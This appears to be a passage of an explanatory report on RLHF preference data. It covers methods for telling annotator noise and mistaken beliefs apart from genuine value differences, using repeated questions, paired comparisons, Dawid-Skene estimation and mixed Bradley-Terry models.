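| Each judges afresh and is as likely to pick x as y | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Everyone thinks x and y equally good, and guesses | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Half always pick x, half always pick y | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Half pick x 80% of the time, half pick it 20% of the time | 50% | 32% | 0% |

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous forced choices reveal only the overall split. If two populations with the same split call for different treatment, any test that uses only such choices will be wrong at least half the time for one of them. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) similarly proves that, without information about the annotators, no estimator in a broad class that includes maximum likelihood can reliably recover how much their rewards vary, even from unlimited data.

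Asking the same person the same question again provides some of the missing information. In the last row, two different people disagree 50% of the time, and one person disagrees with themselves 32% of the time. The gap of 18 percentage points measures the persistent part of the disagreement. If people's answers are independent given their leanings, the gap is exactly half the variance of those leanings, on a scale from −1 (always picks y) to 1 (always picks x). Here the leanings are 0.6 and −0.6, so the variance is 0.36.

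Repeating a question doesn't distinguish people who waver from people who are indifferent, so developers also need to offer a "no preference" option. In simulations by Saravanan and colleagues, a rule that used only forced choices did little better than chance at identifying whether to smooth out a disagreement, personalise the response or ask for more information. A rule that also used repeated questions and abstentions reliably identified when each of the three was right.

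Developers can keep the cost low by repeating only a small sample of the questions. If 100 annotators each answer one question twice and 32% reverse their answers, the margin of error is about nine percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish that rate from 50%.

### What a second question adds

Developers can also follow the first comparison with a different one. Suppose responses differ only in detail and warmth. Developers first ask annotators to choose between a detailed, warm response and a brief, cold one, then ask the same people to choose between a detailed, cold response and a brief, warm one.

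| Annotators | Pick the detailed response, first question | Pick the detailed response, second question | Choose detailed both times or brief both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half want more detail, half want less | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Half want more warmth, half want less | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Everyone picks at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Each question on its own splits all three populations evenly, but pairing each person's answers distinguishes them. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, prove that two comparisons per person are enough to recover the whole distribution of annotators' preferences if:

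- each person's score for a response is a weighted sum of known features;
- everyone's weights have the same overall size;
- developers can make comparisons in every direction of the feature space and ask enough people.

The proof treats a comparison as a cut that divides the possible weights into two halves. Asking each person one question shows how many people are in each half. People with opposite weights always fall in opposite halves, so if two groups of equal size have opposite weights, their answers cancel out no matter which questions developers ask. Asking each person two questions shows how many people fall in the overlap of two halves, which reveals the opposing groups. The main proof assumes that people never err, but the result extends to noisy choices such as those in the Bradley-Terry model.

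The distinction matters to anyone who cares how benefits are spread. A very warm response helps half the people and harms the other half in the population that disagrees about warmth, but nobody minds it in the population that disagrees only about detail. Average welfare is the same in both cases, and Ge and colleagues show that one comparison per person is enough to maximise it under their assumptions. The earlier examples in which an even vote concealed a loss of average welfare did not make these assumptions about features and weights. Penalising unequal outcomes as well requires the second comparison, or a single question about whether the person *strongly* prefers one response, which has the same weakness as verbal grades.

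Another option is to show each person three responses and ask which is best. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) uses a theorem from economics to show that one such choice per person can identify the distribution of preferences. The conditions include linear scores, enough variation in the responses' features, and no link between a person's type and the responses they see.

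For example, half the annotators might score a short, a medium and a long answer at 2, 0 and −2, and the other half at −2, 0 and 2. Each answer would then win half of its pairwise comparisons. If annotators chose among all three, the short and long answers would each get about 44% of the choices and the medium one about 12%. If everyone were indifferent, each would get a third.

Chidambaram and colleagues tested this on simulated people who each had one of three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and made one choice. When people chose between two options, models trained for the types the method discovered predicted the opposed personalities' choices 52% and 55% of the time, close to guessing. When people chose among three, the models were right 58% of the time for both. Models trained on plentiful data with known personalities reached 76% and 77%, so asking about three options helped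 but left most of the gap.

These methods identify types of annotator, but the doctors who learned from the misleading textbook would also form a type. Developers therefore need further tests to find out why the types differ.

### Do people give the same answer again?

People with settled values should give the same answer when asked twice, unless they are careless. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a test in which ten participants compared pairs of chatbot responses and judged them again three days later. They preferred the same response both times in 68% of 75 comparisons, and in 59% (17 of 29) of those where they had originally found one response only slightly better. The researchers therefore evaluated their models only on comparisons with a clear preference.

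The sample is small, so these numbers are imprecise, but they suggest that much of the disagreement about similar responses could come from unstable judgements. If 32% of judgements reverse, two people with the same preferences will often disagree, and developers who see only one vote from each may mistake this for a difference in preferences.

People can also contradict themselves for different reasons. In PRISM, a 2024 dataset, people from 75 countries rated chatbot responses. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines 44 cases in which a PRISM annotator gave identical content different scores. One annotator gave 87 and then 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The paper classifies 14 cases as preferences that people constructed while answering, and only one as a genuine preference that changed. Its other categories include the lack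 of a real opinion and effects of the measurement itself. The researchers selected these cases for being inconsistent, so the sample doesn't show how common inconsistency is. The paper notes that annotators for the most widely used RLHF datasets rarely rate the same output twice, so developers can't run this check on those datasets.

An annotator's inconsistent ratings are stronger evidence of noise than consistent ratings are of a difference in values. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. When they later saw the same pair in reverse order, their new ratings were always within one point of the old ones. But different annotators agreed only weakly, scoring 0.61 for similarity of form and 0.33 for similarity of meaning on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected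 by chance.

These people were judging similarity in meaning, not saying what a chatbot should do, and they may have had different but stable ideas of what "similar in meaning" covers. A persistent disagreement can therefore come from values, a lasting false belief or a different reading of the question. People may also remember their first answer and repeat it, which makes them look more settled than they are.

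### Do disagreements follow groups or topics?

If disagreement came only from independent errors, knowing that two people disagreed about one response would not help predict whether they would disagree about the next. A difference in values should produce a pattern. Someone who prefers brief medical answers may also prefer brief legal ones, and people who share a religion may answer questions about it alike. Developers can look for such patterns only if they record who made each comparison, and Ge and colleagues report that they typically don't.

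Comparing countries is an obvious way to look for differences of values. Chidambaram and colleagues used polls from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan to simulate 1,900 people who each answered 32 questions. One question was about using the army against drug traffickers, which 84% of Mexicans supported and 13% opposed. The researchers compared a single model with a set of models, one for each type of respondent discovered, and scored each country by the model that suited it best.

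| Country | Single model's accuracy | Best type's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 68.1% | 71.0% |
| Indonesia | 73.2% | 71.5% |
| Mexico | 75.4% | 74.7% |
| Pakistan | 75.4% | 76.7% |

Separating the types helped in two countries and hurt slightly in the other two. This is poor evidence about how much real values vary between countries, because the simulation draws each Mexican's answer at random from the Mexican percentages and so treats all disagreement within Mexico as noise. The 13% who oppose using the army may be the same people who oppose other uses of force, but the simulation removes that pattern from the data.

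A pattern of disagreement between groups can also have causes other than values. People in two countries may disagree about the army because they value order differently, have read different claims about crime, or live where the army behaves differently. If they had the same information and were judging the same case, only the difference in values would remain.

### Do they shrink with information or discussion?

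Two of patient a's supporters in the ethics committee vote changed their votes when they learned a's real age, which showed that their original votes rested on an error. Developers could run the same test on a larger scale. They would select pairs on which annotators disagree, give a random half of the annotators a reliable source on the disputed facts, and ask everyone again. The half without the source would show how many people change their answers through ordinary inconsistency, which developers might otherwise mistake for an effect of the source.

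Suppose 40% of annotators prefer a response that recommends an outdated dosage, and half of the annotators are then shown the current guideline. If the share falls to 5% in that half and stays at 38% in the other, most of the disagreement was about a fact. If it stays near 40% in both halves, the annotators who prefer the response might care more about something else in it, or they might distrust the guideline.

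Comparing experts with other people takes less work, but the results are harder to interpret. Experts may agree with each other more than other people do because they know more, or because they had the same teachers. Their agreement is better evidence of knowledge if they also do well on questions with independently known answers.

Discussion can bring annotators closer to experts by correcting misunderstandings or by teaching annotators which answers the organisers want. In *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026), seven trained annotators coded chatbot responses independently, attended a workshop to resolve their disagreements, and then coded independently again. The researchers compared both rounds with the judgements of three experts. This comparison can show whether the annotators moved closer to the experts, but not which of these caused the change.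 Asking annotators why they changed their answers would help to separate the two.

The wording of instructions can itself cause annotators to disagree. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes earlier work in which paraphrasing the guidelines lowered agreement between annotators from 0.81 to 0.72, on a scale where 1 is perfect, even though the annotators confirmed that both versions described the same task. Developers should check whether a disagreement persists when the question is clearer before they attribute it to different values.

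### What annotators disagree about

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two datasets of real comparisons. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. After setting aside pairs on which everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference, they found that annotators disagreed about which response was better on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. HelpSteer2's original release left out the pairs with high disagreement, so its users could not see how common they were.

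The researchers read samples of these disagreements and sorted their likely causes into ten categories. A disagreement could have several causes.

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request, which the responses interpret differently | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
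| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Refusing on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual taste rather than annotators' errors. The table makes this plausible but doesn't prove it, because they inferred the causes from the responses without asking the annotators for their reasons or giving them the same pairs again. Two responses may differ in length, for example, even though the annotators disagreed only because one of them clicked the wrong button. Three of the researchers labelled 50 more examples from each dataset to check the categories, and their agreement was only moderate, at just under 0.6, where 1 is perfect.

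Disagreement about responses to an unclear request is also hard to classify as either error or a difference of values. Asked to "pretend you are a postgresql server", one chatbot described itself as a database and another displayed a database prompt. Annotators who disagree about these responses may have the same values and make no mistake, but guess differently about what the user wanted, which the user could clarify in one sentence.

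The researchers also trained reward models on each dataset and measured how well the models separated pairs on which annotators strongly disagreed from other pairs. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0.65 means the model ranks a random divisive pair as more divisive than a random other pair 65% of the time.

| Reward model | Score on MultiPref | Score on HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 0.46 | 0.48 |
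| Bradley-Terry, every annotator's label | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Average and spread, Siththaranjan's method | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Average and spread, Zhang's method | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Predicted distribution of 1-to-5 ratings | not tested | 0.65 |

Keeping every label did not help the Bradley-Terry models, because a small gap between two scores can mean either that people disagree or that they find the responses about equally good. Zhang's version of the average-and-spread model also uses ties and strength of preference, and allows people's opinions of two similar responses to rise and fall together. It predicted roughly two thirds of individual choices correctly, about the same as the Bradley-Terry models. Even the best-scoring models miss many divisive pairs, and detecting a pair doesn't show why people disagree about it.

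Language models that stand in for human judges had the same weakness. On MultiPref, one picked a winner in 74% of the pairs on which people disagreed and 73% of those on which they agreed. When people disagreed about whether a chatbot should refuse, it favoured the response that complied in 68% of cases and the refusal in 18%. Asking such a judge again is not a good test of settled values either. *Prompt Lottery* found that agreement between repeated runs was 0.89 under fixed prompts but only 0.39 with a setting that makes the model's output more random.

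### One true label or several perspectives

Statisticians have long used patterns of disagreement to estimate who is unreliable. In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for cases such as several doctors assessing the same patients, when nobody knows the correct assessments. It assumes that each case has one true label and that each annotator has their own error rates, and estimates both together:

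1. Guess each case's true label from the majority.
2. Compare each annotator's labels with those guesses to estimate the annotator's error rates.
3. Recalculate the probability of each true label, giving more weight to annotators who seem reliable.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the estimates settle.

The method can estimate separate error rates for each true label, so it can allow for a doctor who rarely misses an illness but often diagnoses one in healthy patients. *Inferring object rankings based on noisy pairwise comparisons from multiple annotators* (2016) applies the same idea to comparisons. Its model assumes one true order of the objects and learns how reliable each annotator is.

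These models can go badly wrong when there is no single true label. Suppose three annotators always choose the shorter of two responses and two always choose the longer. The Dawid-Skene method will estimate an error rate of zero for the first three and 100% for the other two. If one annotator from the majority and both from the minority then judge a new pair, the method will label the shorter response as correct, even though two of the three votes were for the longer one.

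A model with two types of annotator fits the same choices equally well. In that model, 60% of annotators want short responses, 40% want long ones, and nobody is mistaken. The comparisons alone can't distinguish the two models, but other evidence can. Careless annotators choosing between two options are right about half the time, so an annotator who is wrong every time must have another reason, such as a different preference or a misread instruction. Developers can also mix in questions with known answers. If the two annotators do well on those, carelessness can't explain their choices about length.

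Chidambaram and colleagues fit models of several types of annotator, using repeated estimation similar to Dawid and Skene's. Suppose one type picks the shorter response 90% of the time and the other 20%, and both are equally common. An annotator who picks it in two of three comparisons has a 72% chance of belonging to the first type. The method weights that annotator's comparisons by 72% when it refits the first type's model and by 28% when it refits the second's, then recalculates every annotator's probabilities. The researchers have to choose the number of types, and they acknowledge that real preferences probably vary continuously.

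### Different kinds of feedback

Most kinds of feedback leave room for both mistakes and differences of values, in different proportions. The table suggests what to check in each.

| Feedback | What annotators can get wrong | What they can want differently | Useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical or factual correctness | Whether the answer is true | How much explanation to include | Compare with a proof or reliable source |
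| Quality of a summary | Whether it is faithful to the text | Length and emphasis | Have annotators reread the text, then ask again |
| Tone and format | What the user asked for | Almost everything else | Clarify the request and repeat the question |
| Refusals | How likely and how serious the harm is | How much risk to accept | Provide evidence about the harm, then ask again |
| Contested political questions | What a policy would do | Which effects matter most | Settle the facts where possible, then compare groups |
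| Principles for a constitution | How a model would behave under them | How it should behave | Show examples of that behaviour, then ask again |

Judgments of correctness are closest to the five doctors' case, although annotators can all miss the same subtle flaw in a proof. The residents' case is closer to judgments of tone, but a person who reverses their choice three days later has shown little preference about tone.

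Feedback on summaries mixes errors with differences of values. One annotator may reject a summary because it misstates the main finding, and another may prefer it because it is short. A single overall choice doesn't record these reasons, so developers could ask about faithfulness and length separately. Even then, the judgements may not be fully separate. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which people's ratings of a response's correctness almost perfectly matched their ratings of its overall quality. People may have cared most about correctness, or a good overall impression may have raised their ratings of correctness.

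Error is harder to tell from a difference of values when people disagree about refusals. Two people may disagree about whether to answer a question on household chemicals because one thinks the answer would help a poisoner and the other thinks it is on every product label. Checking the labels could settle that. If they then agree that the answer would help one poisoner and protect thousands of families, they may still disagree about whether to give it.

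The same is true of political questions and principles. Someone may support the principle that a chatbot should defer to professionals because they think professionals are usually right, then withdraw that support after seeing the chatbot defer to a bad one. Someone else may want the chatbot to respect professional authority even when it is wrong. Halpern and colleagues also point out that applying a constitution requires discretion when its principles conflict, so annotators who agree on every principle may still disagree about how to apply them.

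### A model for mixed cases

When one comparison involves both a common standard and different values, a model can have a term for each. Let q(x) be a quality of response x that everyone recognises, and let v_g(x) be the extra value that group g gives it. The probability that an annotator from group g prefers x to y is then

σ(k × [q(x) − q(y) + v_g(x) − v_g(y)]),

where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model and k is the annotator's reliability. Someone who clicks at random has k = 0 and picks each response half the time. To keep the terms separate, the group values for each response must average to zero. Otherwise the model could move any amount from q to every group's v without changing its predictions.

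For example, response x might criticise a user's essay accurately but bluntly, while response y is gentle but misses a flaw. The shared term favours x by 1. Half the annotators like bluntness, which adds 1.5, and half dislike it, which subtracts 1.5. If k is 1 for everyone, the first half pick x 92% of the time and the second half 38%, so x wins 65% of the votes. A single Bradley-Terry fit to this pair would score x 0.62 higher than y, which wouldn't show that the second half usually prefer y.

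Carelessness can still look like a mild preference. An annotator who picks x 73% of the time could have k = 1 and a lead of 1 for x, or k = 0.5 and a lead of 2. Questions with known answers can help estimate k, if annotators answer them as carefully as the rest.

The larger difficulty is that both terms mix errors with values. The shared term contains whatever the groups have in common, including mistakes as well as values, and the group term contains whatever sets them apart, including false beliefs that only one group holds. If half the annotators learned an outdated dosage, the model will count their mistake as a difference in values.

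Developers can investigate this by giving both groups the current guideline, asking them again and refitting the model. If the group terms fall from 1.5 to 0.3, most of the difference came from beliefs about the dosage. The remaining 0.3 might come from a difference in values or from people who read the guideline and didn't believe it.
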